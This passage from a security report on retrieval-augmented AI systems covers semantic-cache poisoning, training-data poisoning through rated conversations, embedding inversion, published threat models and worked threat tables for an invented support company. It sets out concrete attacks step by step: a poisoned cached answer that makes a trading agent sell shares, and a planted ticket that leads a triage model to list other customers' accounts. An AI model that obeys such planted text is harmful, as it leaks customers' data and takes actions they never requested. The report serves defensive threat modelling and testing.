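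### Semantic caches

A semantic cache reuses its answer to an earlier question *q*ᵢ for a new question *q* if

sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold saves more money but produces more wrong matches. If an answer is right for 2% of all questions and the threshold lets it match 2.5% of them, at least a fifth of those matches are wrong (1 − 2/2.5).

An attacker can deliberately cause wrong matches. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with a request that will produce the answer they want, then adds words that move its vector close to that of a common question. The model answers and the cache stores the result. The next user who asks the common question receives the attacker's answer. The model never processes that user's question, so checking their prompt for injected instructions would find nothing.

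The more practical version of the attack does most of its searching on the attacker's own embedding model. It captured 83% of the target questions on the open-source cache GPTCache, 78% on Amazon's Bedrock service and 87% on Microsoft's Azure. When the attacker's embedding model differed from the cache's, between 50% and 87% of attempts still worked.

In one demonstration, a cached answer included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a trading agent about market news, the agent placed that order from her account. If the cache had stored only text, the answer could have misinformed her but couldn't have triggered the sale.

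Park's vector-cache attack targets Pandora's cache, which stores titles and their content. A question similar to a planted title retrieves the planted content, which Pandora then passes to a model to summarise. The model can follow any instructions in that content. This attack is closer to poisoning a retrieval store, and a detector placed before the summarising step could at least examine the text.

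### Fine-tuning on logged conversations

Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting concerns training, where a conversation influences other users more slowly and less directly. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like those in the conversations selected for training, without putting the planted text into any later prompt.

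Companies often choose conversations for training that users rated highly, but an attacker can give his own conversations high ratings. Suppose the support company trains on 20,000 well-rated conversations, and only 30 concern refunds on purchases from resellers. If an attacker added 50 conversations that all gave the same wrong refund rule, they would make up about 0.25% of the data but 50 of the 80 conversations on that subject. The attacker would first have to get the assistant to state the wrong rule, perhaps by asserting it in the question. The number of examples needed to change the model's answers depends on the model and the training, so this arithmetic shows only that planted conversations can be a small share of the data and still be most of the data on one subject.

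Deleting a planted log entry after training doesn't undo its effect. The company would have to retrain from an earlier version of the model, which it can do only if it has kept that version and knows which conversations went into the new one.

### Embedded logs

Agent memories and semantic caches create embeddings that a thief could invert. Embedding a log to search it or to group complaints by subject creates them too. The caches that Zhang and colleagues attacked use embeddings of users' prompts as keys, and Dong and colleagues' agents find old requests by their embeddings. One of those agents used text-embedding-ada-002, and Morris and colleagues have released an inverter for that model.

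Many logged prompts are as short as the chatbot instructions that Elaasar and Lopes inverted, which are probably the closest published test.

Redacting a log doesn't change vectors already computed from it. The redacted text can even help a thief guess what was removed, because it supplies the surrounding wording, which guesses at the refund limit also require. Suppose an entry now reads "My name is [redacted] and you charged me twice", but its vector comes from the original. A thief who has both can put each of 100,000 full names into the gap, embed the results and look for a match with the stored vector. At about 15 tokens each, this would cost around 15 cents at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quoted.

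The company should therefore redact text before embedding it. As with chunks from the wiki, every vector, cached answer and memory record also needs the identifier of the entry it came from. Otherwise the text may expire after 14 days while its vector stays in a complaints index for years.

Caches can also leak information through response times, even if nobody steals the stored data. A reused answer arrives faster than a new one, and Zhang and colleagues use this difference to tell whether their attack has worked. Earlier research they cite used response times to recover other users' private prompts.

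### Defences and how well they work

The basic defence is to treat logs as untrusted input, regardless of how they entered the store. Pandey and Bhujang tested simple versions of this defence and report that average attack success fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. But half the attacks in that average rarely worked even without a defence, so the first three rows below show averages for only the false approvals and the fake log endings, across all three tasks.

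| Defence | Attack | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | Planted log text | Success down from 51% to 33% |
| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | Planted log text | Success down from 51% to 23% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed outputs | Planted log text | Success down from 51% to 24% |
| Clean user-supplied text out of telemetry | False diagnoses | Attacks blocked, with no loss in the agent's normal performance |
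| Have GPT-4o flag risky requests | MINJA | 32% to 91% caught; up to 68% of harmless requests flagged |
| Add a secret phrase to each question before embedding it | Cache collisions | Hit rate down by 10 to 21 percentage points |

Fixed outputs offer limited protection because a misled model can still pick the wrong option from a short list. In labelling tasks, attempts to get a false approval succeeded 33% of the time with fixed outputs and 15% with marking alone.

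Pasquini and colleagues built both the telemetry cleaner and the attack it blocked, so an independent test would be useful. The cleaner's approach makes sense because an agent diagnosing a server fault seldom needs the words a visitor typed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replacing the full text in agents' records with identifiers and pointers to save money. This would also keep planted text out of the reading model's prompt until something followed the pointer. It wouldn't suit a grader, which has to read the question to judge a reply.

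Dong and colleagues' tests of request screening show how much a detector can depend on knowing the attack. A detection prompt that described the patient-swapping trick caught at least 96% of attack requests to the hospital agents but none of those to the shopping and question-answering agents. The general prompt in the table worked to some degree for all the agents, but it flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on one hospital database.

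Taking tools away from the reading model limits the damage but doesn't make its output trustworthy. The analyst model in Pandey and Bhujang's study had no tools, but its output still left out attacks that the people relying on it needed to know about. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict, and never letting it recommend inaction without evidence that software can check. Showing the raw entry beside the summary should help too, since Gemini's interface didn't show the planted text.

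Separate memories and caches for each user are the most promising untested measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that a per-user cache would stop one user's planted answer from reaching another, though fewer answers would be reused. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking an account, but that is much harder than typing questions into one's own. If the support company wants a shared cache for common questions, it could fill it only with questions that staff wrote. *LaCache* (2026) proposes keeping the cache shared but comparing the beginning of a new answer with the beginning of the cached one before reusing it. Its guarantee against collisions depends on two assumptions about how answers differ, which its tests support.

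Separate memories wouldn't have stopped ZombieAgent, which corrupted the victim's own memory, but recording provenance might have. If ChatGPT had recorded that the two rules came from a shared file and asked the user to confirm them, she could have refused. A shared memory needs the same record of authorship as a retrieval store.

Expiry would limit how long a planted entry lasts. Dong and colleagues note that it wouldn't prevent an attack in which the entry is planted shortly before the victim's question. A planted rule could also include an instruction for the assistant to save it again.

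A company should review the conversations it selects before training on them, but a random sample is a weak check. In the refund example, a reviewer who read 200 of the 20,000 conversations at random would miss all 50 planted ones about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Grouping the conversations by subject and account first would make 50 similar ones much easier to notice, unless the attacker had spread them over many accounts.

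## What published threat models cover and what incident records show

A company that wants to check its stores for these attacks can start from the risk lists that security bodies maintain and the more formal methods that researchers have proposed. Most of these lists and methods cover planted documents well but logs poorly.

The most general published threat models are MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against machine-learning systems, kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe how a defender uses it to take one attack and decide whether each of its steps could happen in the product. According to *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026), ATLAS doesn't model the stages of a RAG pipeline, so the defender has to work out which store each step would touch.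 NIST's taxonomy also covers machine learning in general, but it is useful for indirect prompt injection because it states the access the attacker needs.

Five other schemes deal more directly with the stores. One is OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, whose current edition came out on 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

| Scheme | Retrieval store | Embedding store | Logs | Attacker's access | Test |
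|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 for 2026 | Under prompt injection and data poisoning | Yes, including inversion | Under sensitive information disclosure | In example scenarios | In a separate testing guide |
| FINOS, entry on vector stores | Poisoning by someone with access | Yes, including inversion | In the summary only | In part | None |
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Poisoning, leakage and membership inference | Visible to some attackers, but no definition of inversion | Missing | Four types of attacker | Formal games |
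| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Under "dataset" and "inputs" | Under "dataset" | Under "monitoring criteria" | Nine capabilities | A review procedure |
| Nouyep and colleagues | 20 of 41 risks | 3 of 41 risks | Missing | By point of entry | A filter that lists relevant risks |

Threat models that cover prompt logs can still describe them misleadingly. FINOS groups prompt logs with embeddings and caches and describes them all as "not directly human-readable". That is true of embeddings, but prompt logs are usually plain text.

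OWASP's 2025 entry on vector weaknesses treats logs only as a defence and recommends detailed, immutable records of what the system retrieves. Such records help investigators, but a company can't delete a customer's message from a log that nobody can alter. An immutable log should therefore hold document identifiers instead of the text.

The 2026 edition is better on this point. Its entry on sensitive information disclosure lists logs, telemetry, retrieved chunks and embeddings as channels for data leaks, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) and Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters*. A reviewer who reads only the entry on vectors will miss this. For logs, OWASP's data-security guide from March 2026 is probably a better starting point. OWASP says the guide covers data from training sets through to user prompts and model outputs, and SecureFlag's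 summary mentions weak access controls on logging systems.

### Attacks written as games

In their formal threat model, published in September 2025, Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game between an attacker and a referee. The referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to include a certain document in the knowledge base. The attacker asks the system a question, sees the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document was included. An attacker who learned nothing would be right half the time. The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can beat one half by more than a negligible amount, δ.

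A company can't test every possible attacker, but it could play this game with an employee as the attacker. In each of 100 trials, it could decide at random whether to add a test contract to a copy of its store, then have the employee guess from the assistant's answers whether the contract was there. Sixty-five correct guesses would be a clear sign of a leak.

Their proposed defence adds random noise to each document's relevance score before the system picks the top *k*. They conclude that this limits the attacker's advantage to δ. But the definition of differential privacy they start from also lets the probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, which their conclusion omits. With ε = 1, an attacker could still be right e/(1 + e) of the time, or 73%, after a single question. The noise would also have an average size of 1, which would make the ranking close to random in the earlier double-charge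 example, where the four passages had scores between 0.86 and 0.99.

The definition of poisoning is simpler. If *D* is the original knowledge base and *P* the set of planted documents, the attack succeeds for a question *q*\* when

*R*(*q*\*; *D* ∪ *P*) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅

which means that the retriever *R* returns at least one planted document. This matches only the first of Zou and colleagues' two conditions, retrieval. Under this definition an attack succeeds even if the model ignores the planted text, and a false refund limit counts as the same attack as an instruction to email someone's account details, although different defences work against each.

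Another definition covers leakage, in which an attacker asks a question with two parts. One part mentions a subject so that the system retrieves passages about it, and the other tells the model to repeat them. The attack succeeds if the answer is similar enough to a stored document. The attacker types the instruction directly, so this isn't indirect prompt injection.

The scheme does not define embedding inversion, although its white-box attackers can see the embeddings. It would be easy to add a definition in which the attacker receives a vector and wins by producing a text close enough to the original. The scheme does not cover logs either, and the closest it comes is a remark that an informed attacker may know some of the system's earlier outputs.

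### Starting from the assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel proposed their method in May 2025 as an alternative to analysing one attack at a time. They identify eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, monitoring criteria, monitoring results, and settings such as the learning rate. For each vulnerability in a product, the defender records which of these assets it affects and what it would let an attacker do to them. The defender then looks up the attacks those capabilities make possible.

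Suppose a reviewer finds that every engineer at the support company can search its traces. She records that this access lets someone read customers' inputs in full and, because the traces contain retrieved chunks, parts of the wiki. She can then list the attacks it helps, such as learning the refund limit or which phrases retrieve which pages. If researchers later publish an attack that requires partial knowledge of the store, she can check it against her notes without reviewing the product again.

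Companies using the method also write down what they assume about suppliers whose systems they can't inspect. The support company might assume that its database supplier's staff can read every vector. If the vectors can be inverted, the company knows what it is trusting the supplier with before anything goes wrong.

The paper's treatment of logs is confusing. It lists the same five items under both "inputs" and "monitoring criteria": the user's input, the conversation so far, retrieved text, tool descriptions and tool results. The model's answers are under "outputs". A prompt-completion log contains all of these, so it is spread across three types of asset, and nothing in the list prompts the reviewer to ask how long the company keeps the combined record or who can search it. The reviewer would do better to add the log as a separate asset.

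### A catalogue of 38 attacks

Nouyep and colleagues published a meta-model in October 2026 that links attacks to their causes and consequences. They drew on 43 publications to build a catalogue of 8 attack surfaces, 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations. A typical chain starts at document ingestion, where an attacker can poison the store. The attack exploits insufficient checking that data is authentic (CWE-345 in MITRE's list of software weaknesses). The risk is a loss of integrity in the stored documents, for which the catalogue lists 11 mitigations.

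A reviewer can filter the catalogue by six properties of a system: the kind of RAG it uses, where its documents come from, how exposed it is to the network, whether it remembers conversations, where the language model runs, and whether it can take actions. Suppose the support assistant uses a cloud model and doesn't remember conversations. Five risks don't apply because it handles only text and has no knowledge graph. A sixth doesn't apply because it has no memory, which leaves 35. The cloud model makes three confidentiality risks worse.

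The assistant can also send email, so the filter adds an attack surface for actions. But the catalogue has no attacks for that surface, so the list of risks stays the same. This gap is serious because a planted ticket does far more harm if the assistant can choose an email's recipient. The catalogue also treats attacks one at a time, as Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't represent a chain like EchoLeak, in which an injection led to data theft.

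None of the six properties covers where the company stores its vectors or logs. The company could send its vectors to a new supplier and turn on full tracing, and the filter would still return the same 35 risks. Nouyep and colleagues treat vector indexing as an internal step that attackers can reach only through earlier steps. UpGuard's findings contradict this, because anonymous visitors could directly read and change records in the open Chroma databases it found.

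The catalogue's claims of coverage also need checking. Nouyep and colleagues rate OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses as fully covered, but they match it only to corpus poisoning and data theft from the corpus. The OWASP entry also lists embedding inversion. All three embedding risks have at least one mitigation, but the rules allow mitigations based on "logical deduction", without any test. The catalogue is therefore more useful for finding attacks a reviewer hadn't thought of than as evidence that a system is protected.

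### OWASP's ranking for 2026

OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 it gave votes three-quarters of the weight and incident records one quarter. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that OWASP built classifiers to sort them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that there were 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

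The last column of this table shows where different attacks on the support company would probably fall.

| Rank in 2026 | Entry | Rank in 2025 | Example at the support company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A planted ticket changes what the assistant does |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Someone reads customers' details in the traces |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can email any address |
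| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A downloaded embedding model isn't what it claims to be |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | A false refund limit gets into the store |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker runs up the bill with costly requests |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Staff act on a wrong refund limit |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer gets the assistant to recite the refund page |
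| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A thief inverts stolen vectors |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | An image in a reply sends data out |

An entry number is ambiguous without its year. "LLM08" referred to vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025 and now refers to hidden context exposure, so a company that labelled its controls by number has to relabel them.

Accounts differ on whether the scope of the vector entry has changed. Invicti says it has not. The 2025 text is about RAG systems, but Respan says the 2026 entry also covers agent memory, semantic caches and deduplication software. If Respan is right, the entry now covers most of the places where a company might keep embeddings without thinking of them as databases.

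The embedding store may still be at risk even though OWASP ranks vector weaknesses ninth, because OWASP ranks types of failure and a single theft can belong to several. If someone copies the support company's vectors and inverts them, the incident fits both the second-place and ninth-place categories. The ranking is also relative. Advait Patel, a cloud-security engineer, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, and the same may be true of vector weaknesses. The published accounts don't say how many incidents fell in each category, so an outsider can't tell how much the vote and the records each contributed to the ninth-place ranking.

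### Why prompt injection has so few records

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which was near the top on both measures, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection must have had a large lead among the voters.

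In its report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may be partly right, since filters do stop careless attacks. But the explanation is hard to disprove, because one could take a high count as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that defenders are working hard. OWASP treats the high count for misinformation as direct evidence of risk.

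The explanation also conflicts with what Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs: that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, successful attacks should be getting more common. Both claims could be true if companies now limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds, but the attack chains against Copilot, Gemini and Rovo got past the limits that large vendors had set.

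Under-reporting is at least as plausible, since victims of attacks like EchoLeak might never notice them. Flaws in hosted services can also go unrecorded after the vendor fixes them. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about the three ReLeak chains, public vulnerability databases had details of only one. This single case shows that a demonstrated injection can be missing from the sources OWASP used.

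Vulnerability databases are also skewed towards flaws in software that many people install. A bug in Chroma gets an entry listing the affected versions so that users can update, but a planted ticket that manipulates one company's private assistant doesn't, because nobody else has a product to fix. For the same reason, these databases would tend to miss a Chroma server that its owner left without a password.

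Some injections may also be in the data under a different label. EchoLeak began with prompt injection, disclosed sensitive information, and sent it out through an image that the browser fetched automatically. According to Invicti, the entry on improper output handling now covers that last step. A classifier that gave each record one label could reasonably have chosen prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or improper output handling.

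Prompt injection could be outside the top ten categories and still have hundreds of records. If each record had one label, the category in eleventh place could hold at most one-eleventh of the 6,639 classified records, or 603. OWASP also left 1,075 records unclassified, about 14% of the total, and a few hundred injections among them could have changed the order.

The simplest explanation is that criminals rarely use prompt injection because easier methods work. The many leaked keys and databases left open are consistent with this. But rare criminal use wouldn't by itself explain a low count in vulnerability databases, which include flaws that researchers report whether or not a criminal has used them.

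The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* could help to separate these explanations. It maps more than 7,000 entries to OWASP's 2025 categories and has a column for CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws. If prompt injection were rare among entries with a CVE number but common among the rest, the bias toward software flaws would account for much of the low count. If it were rare in both groups, defence, under-reporting and genuine rarity would all remain possible. For now, the low count is weak evidence about how often prompt injection happens, and OWASP's explanation for it is untested.

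### Comparing the stores' exposure

The evidence supports different claims about retrieval stores, embedding stores and logs, and all of them are narrower than the claim that these stores hold the most exposed data a company has.

Published attacks involve the retrieval store more often than embeddings or prompts. In the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 16 of the 38 attacks enter through document ingestion, and 20 of the 41 risks affect the stored documents, but only three affect embeddings and one affects prompts. These numbers depend on what researchers chose to study and on how Nouyep and colleagues searched. They ran six searches of paper titles on a preprint server, and every search term included "RAG", so a paper called *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* would not have matched. No search term mentioned logs. They also searched other databases and followed references,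 but the low figures for embeddings and prompts may still largely reflect the search.

Recorded exposures have instead mainly involved logs and stored chats. The DeepSeek and Chat & Ask AI exposures were far larger than any that researchers have documented from a planted document. However, the record is biased toward open servers, which security researchers look for because they are easy to find with a scan. An internet scan can't find a planted ticket inside a private assistant.

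The embedding store has the weakest incident record. The open Chroma databases and support-ticket stores that researchers described held readable text, so attackers had no need to invert embeddings. Inversion would also be hard to confirm, because it leaves no trace in the victim's logs once the vectors have been copied. If the text later appeared online, the company would struggle to tell whether it came from the vectors or from one of the many plain-text copies. The case for protecting vectors therefore depends on laboratory results, which are strong for short texts and weak for long ones.

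None of these sources compares how often the three stores leak with how often a company's ordinary mailboxes, file shares and customer databases do. That would require the number of systems of each kind and the share that leaked. UpGuard came closest, for one product. It found that about 35% of the Chroma databases it could reach from the internet returned data to an anonymous visitor. Nobody has published how many Chroma databases are on private networks, so the rate across all Chroma databases could be far lower. There is also no comparable figure for mailboxes.

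Without such figures, calling any store "most exposed" is a guess. The evidence better supports the claim that companies tend to overlook these stores. Nouyep and colleagues reviewed 43 publications but included no entry for logs, and the engineer in tianpan.co's story sent medical summaries to an outside vendor during a hackathon. A company can find out how exposed its own stores are without industry rates by listing who outside the company can write to each store and who can read it.

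## A threat model for each store, worked through

At the invented company, a security reviewer draws up that list by reading the system's settings and asking who holds which passwords. Her findings are also invented, but most of them resemble things that have gone wrong elsewhere.

She fills in one table per store, each with the same nine columns. The access column lists the minimum access an attacker needs, because assuming more, such as a stolen administrator password, would make the attack look rarer than it is. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) uses "insert-only" for an attacker who can add documents to a store but can't read or delete what is there. Most attacks through the ticket form need only insert-only access.

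The test column gives a check that staff can run with only the attacker's access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for tests by the security company Gray Swan, which placed injections only where an arbitrary outsider could reasonably have put them. Writing a hostile chunk straight into the database would not test the form, the spam filter or the parser.

### The retrieval store

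The store has three sources. The first is the wiki, which all 150 employees can edit, so its least trusted author is an attacker with a stolen staff password. The second is tickets, which anyone on the internet can file. The third, which nobody mentioned to the reviewer, is the invoices that customers attach to their tickets. The parser extracts the text of those too, including any hidden text.

The text was copied without its permissions, so each chunk has a source and a date but no list of readers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that a search library such as FAISS doesn't track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to keep track of both.

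Only the support assistant reads the store directly. It can look up any account number, and it can send data out in three ways: by emailing any recipient, by including images in its replies that load from outside sites, and by replying to whoever wrote in.

| Asset | Who can write | Who or what can read | Access the attacker needs | Steps | Harm | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
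| Account details the assistant looks up | Anyone, by ticket or attachment | The assistant | Insert-only | File a ticket; another customer's question retrieves it; the assistant obeys and emails her details out | A stranger gets her invoices and address | Search only the asker's own tickets; let code set the recipient and the account; send plain text | From a new outside account, file a ticket requesting a copy to a test mailbox; ask matching questions from a second account | Customers' text that staff have pasted into the wiki |
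| Correct answers about refunds | Anyone, by ticket; all staff, by wiki | The assistant and support staff | Insert-only | File tickets that state a false limit; refund questions retrieve them | The company promises money it doesn't owe | Answer policy questions only from wiki pages with a named owner | Plant a false limit in a test ticket and ask 20 refund questions | An attacker with a staff password |
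| Staff-only wiki pages | Staff | The assistant, and through it any customer | A customer's question | Ask about refunds; the search retrieves the page; the reply repeats it | Customers learn the limit and the manager's name | Store each page's reader list with its chunks and filter before ranking | Put a nonsense phrase on a restricted page, ask about it as a customer, and search the replies | Reader lists up to a day out of date |

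With the control in the bottom row, the assistant can't use the refund page to answer customers who aren't allowed to read it. The head of support would have to split the page into a version for customers and an internal version with the limit and the manager's name.

Xu and colleagues label each attack by the point in the pipeline where the attacker acts, and each defence by the point where it intervenes. Under the same labels, the top row has controls that act when the system searches and when it sends, but none that acts when the ticket arrives. The reviewer accepts this gap because a support form has to take complaints from strangers, but she asks for a limit on tickets per account.

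### The embedding store

The company believes it keeps its text on its own servers and sends the database supplier only vectors, identifiers and metadata. The reviewer exports ten records and finds each ticket's subject line in the metadata, where a developer had added it to make search results readable while debugging. Anyone with access to the records can read the subject lines without embedding inversion.

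She finds four ways to read the vectors in bulk. The search service's key can also export the whole collection, and two administrators can do the same from the supplier's console. The supplier keeps nightly backups for 90 days. An analyst still has a file of vectors from a project last spring.

The embedding model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which anyone can pay to query. Wiki chunks are about 300 words long, but half the tickets have fewer than 30 words, so many chunks are the length at which inversion works best. Customers can search only through the assistant, which doesn't show similarity scores. When staff delete a document, a program sends the supplier a delete command for each of the document's chunks, but nobody has checked what the command does.

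| Asset | Who can write | Who or what can read | Access the attacker needs | Steps | Harm | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of short tickets | The ingestion program | The search service, the supplier's administrators, the analyst | A copy of the vectors and a public embedding model | Copy the vectors; train an inverter; run it on the tickets | Customers' names and complaints leak | Remove subject lines; give the search service a key that can't export; delete old exports | Try to export 1,000 records with every key; invert 200 made-up tickets and count the names recovered | The supplier's own staff |
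| The refund limit | The ingestion program | The same | A copy of the vectors and the page's wording | Embed one version per possible limit; pick the match | A former employee learns the current limit | Keep the figure out of the page and have code insert it when needed | Run the guess on a test page with a made-up limit | Other details in standard wording |
| Search results | The ingestion program, and anyone with its key | The search service | A key that can write | Attach vectors close to common questions to the identifier of one's own ticket, and change its customer label | Hostile text reaches many prompts | Give only the ingestion program a write key; check ownership again before text enters the prompt | Re-embed 200 random chunks each week and compare | An attacker who controls the ingestion program |
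| Deleted customers' records | Nobody, after deletion | Anyone with a backup | A copy of the supplier's disk or backup | Extract the deleted vectors and invert them | Data leaks that the company said it had erased | Encrypt each customer's backups under a separate key; destroy the key on erasure | Delete a test customer, restore an old backup, and look for her vectors | Copies made before the control began |

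The ownership check in the search results row has to use the company's own records, because the attacker can change the labels in the vector database.

### The prompt-completion log

Palanisamy and colleagues count query logs among the places where a RAG system can expose sensitive data. The company's log contains far more than queries, and the reviewer has to trace four copies of it before she can fill in any rows.

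| Copy | Fields | Retention | People who can read it | Programs that read it | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing vendor | Instructions, messages, chunks, tool arguments and results, answers | 14 days, or 400 if the customer rated the answer | 40 engineers and the vendor's support staff | A triage model | Bad answers go into the evaluation set |
| Model provider | Prompts and answers | 30 days | A few of the provider's staff | The provider's misuse checks | None, by contract |
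| Crash reports | The last prompt before the crash | One year | 40 engineers | None | Engineers paste them into tickets |
| Evaluation set | 3,000 whole conversations | No end date | 12 engineers and a contractor | A grading model | Every new release |

The triage model reads customer data, though nobody had described it that way. Each morning it reads the previous day's failed requests, groups them by likely cause, and comments on the related support tickets. It can search every customer's traces. Customers see its comments unless someone marks them as internal.

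| Asset | Who can write | Who or what can read | Access the attacker needs | Steps | Harm | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages and retrieved wiki text | Anyone who writes in | Engineers, the vendor's staff, the triage model | One engineer's login | Search the traces for a name or for "refund" | Messages and restricted pages leak | Log chunk identifiers in place of text; redact before sending; keep all text for 14 days | Send a request with a fake card number and a unique phrase, then search every copy for both | Names that redaction misses |
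| The triage model's comments | Anyone whose request fails | Engineers, and customers if the comment is public | Insert-only | Cause a failure whose trace contains a false diagnosis; the model adopts it | Pointless repairs, or other customers' details in a public comment | Keep comments internal; label outsiders' text; show the model one customer at a time | File a ticket that requests a harmless code word in the comment | Misleading summaries |
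| Evidence of an attack | Engineers and the vendor's administrators | Investigators | An engineer's login | Delete the traces after a theft | Nobody can tell what left | Copy metadata to a log that engineers can add to but not change | Try to delete an entry with an engineer's login | Text that expires before anyone investigates |

The row on evidence follows Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues. Their worked example of a company RAG system lists log tampering as a threat and immutable logs as the control. The reviewer limits the immutable log to metadata so that the company can still erase what customers wrote.

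### A ticket that reaches the triage model

Each table covers one store, so an attack that passes through several can look minor in all of them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) separates an injection into parts that include the delivery, the text in the prompt, its persistence, and the channel through which something comes back to the attacker. At the invented company these parts can fall in different stores:

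1. The attacker files a ticket about failed invoice exports. One paragraph resembles a support note. It gives a false cause and asks whoever investigates to list the affected accounts in the ticket.
2. Ingestion stores the ticket and correctly labels it as an outsider's text.
3. He writes in again from the same account, with a request that he knows will fail. The assistant retrieves his earlier ticket, ignores the note, and sends an ordinary apology.
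4. The failure produces a trace with the whole ticket inside it. He repeats the request 20 times.
5. The next morning the triage model finds the same explanation in 20 failures. It searches for other customers with that error and lists them in a comment on his ticket.
6. He opens his ticket and reads the list.

The retrieval store's controls don't help here. Limiting the search to a customer's own tickets doesn't stop an attacker who is retrieving his own, and the email tool never sends anything unusual.

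The label from step 2, which records a text's origin, tends to disappear when the text enters the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for research on retrieval systems that keep this record through the search and into the prompt. The label can also be lost in the log, because the trace stores the prompt as one block with the company's own service account as its author. As a result, 20 copies of one stranger's claim look like 20 internal records that agree.

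Keeping the comments internal stops the attack at step 6 and has almost no downside. Logging identifiers rather than chunks would remove the retrieved copies, but the attacker could put the note in each new message instead. Counting 20 failures from one account as a single failure would make the false cause less persuasive. The triage model may still misinform an engineer after all three changes.

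The chain is hypothetical, and it is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. But *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that attacks pass through more stages over time. Early attacks went from injection to theft in two or three stages. A later one, AgentFlayer, went through five, including a move from one connected system to another.

The reviewer can test the whole route at once by filing a ticket that contains a harmless phrase found nowhere else, then causing a failure. She searches for the phrase in every store, log copy and comment after a day and again after a month. If it turns up somewhere she didn't expect, she adds a row for that place to the threat model.

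### A deleted record that survives in a backup

A customer closes her account in March and asks the company to erase her data. The company deletes her tickets and sends delete commands to the supplier. A search for her records returns nothing, so the company confirms the erasure. In early May, someone steals one of the supplier's backups from late February, before the deletion.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, examined what a delete command leaves on disk. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into Chroma and deleted 500 of them. Chroma stopped returning those records, but its index file still held all 500 vectors, practically unchanged. The type of FAISS index they tried had no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that its vectors stayed too, though the researchers couldn't read its file format to check.

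They then ran a ready-made vec2text inverter on the deleted vectors. It recovered 26% of the personal names and 46% of the places from 98 biographies of living people. It recovered half the surnames and 28% of the diagnoses from 1,000 made-up patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from notes about real intensive-care patients. Training it further on medical text and widening its search raised the score for those notes from about 0.01 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1.

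Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that a thief doesn't need to know the victim's embedding model. They used three other models to compare finished reconstructions with the originals, which tests whether the texts are similar, not whether the inverter works on another model's vectors. When they ran the inverter on OpenAI embeddings, the score was 0.02. The thief in the example would therefore need an inverter built for text-embedding-3-small.

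Ticket text recovered from an embedding may not include the customer's name, but the company's logs could identify them. The metadata log keeps the identifier of every retrieved chunk and the account number from the request for a year, to help investigators. The backup stores the same identifiers beside the vectors. A thief with both the log and the backup can tell whose ticket he is reading, even though each store seemed fairly safe on its own.

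Rebuilding the index removes deleted vectors from the current file but not from older copies. *Ghost Vectors* instead encrypts a customer's vectors and destroys the key, after which the inverter recovered nothing. But the live vectors appear to stay unencrypted, so that the database can search them, until the customer asks for erasure. A backup from the month before would still hold them in readable form. To cover backups, the supplier has to encrypt each customer's records from the start and store the keys somewhere that the same backup doesn't copy. The paper adds that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable from the disk.

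The company can use the same key for the account numbers in its metadata log. Destroying the key then breaks the link between the customer and her old chunk identifiers without changing the log's entries, which are supposed to stay as written.

### A risk estimate with invented numbers

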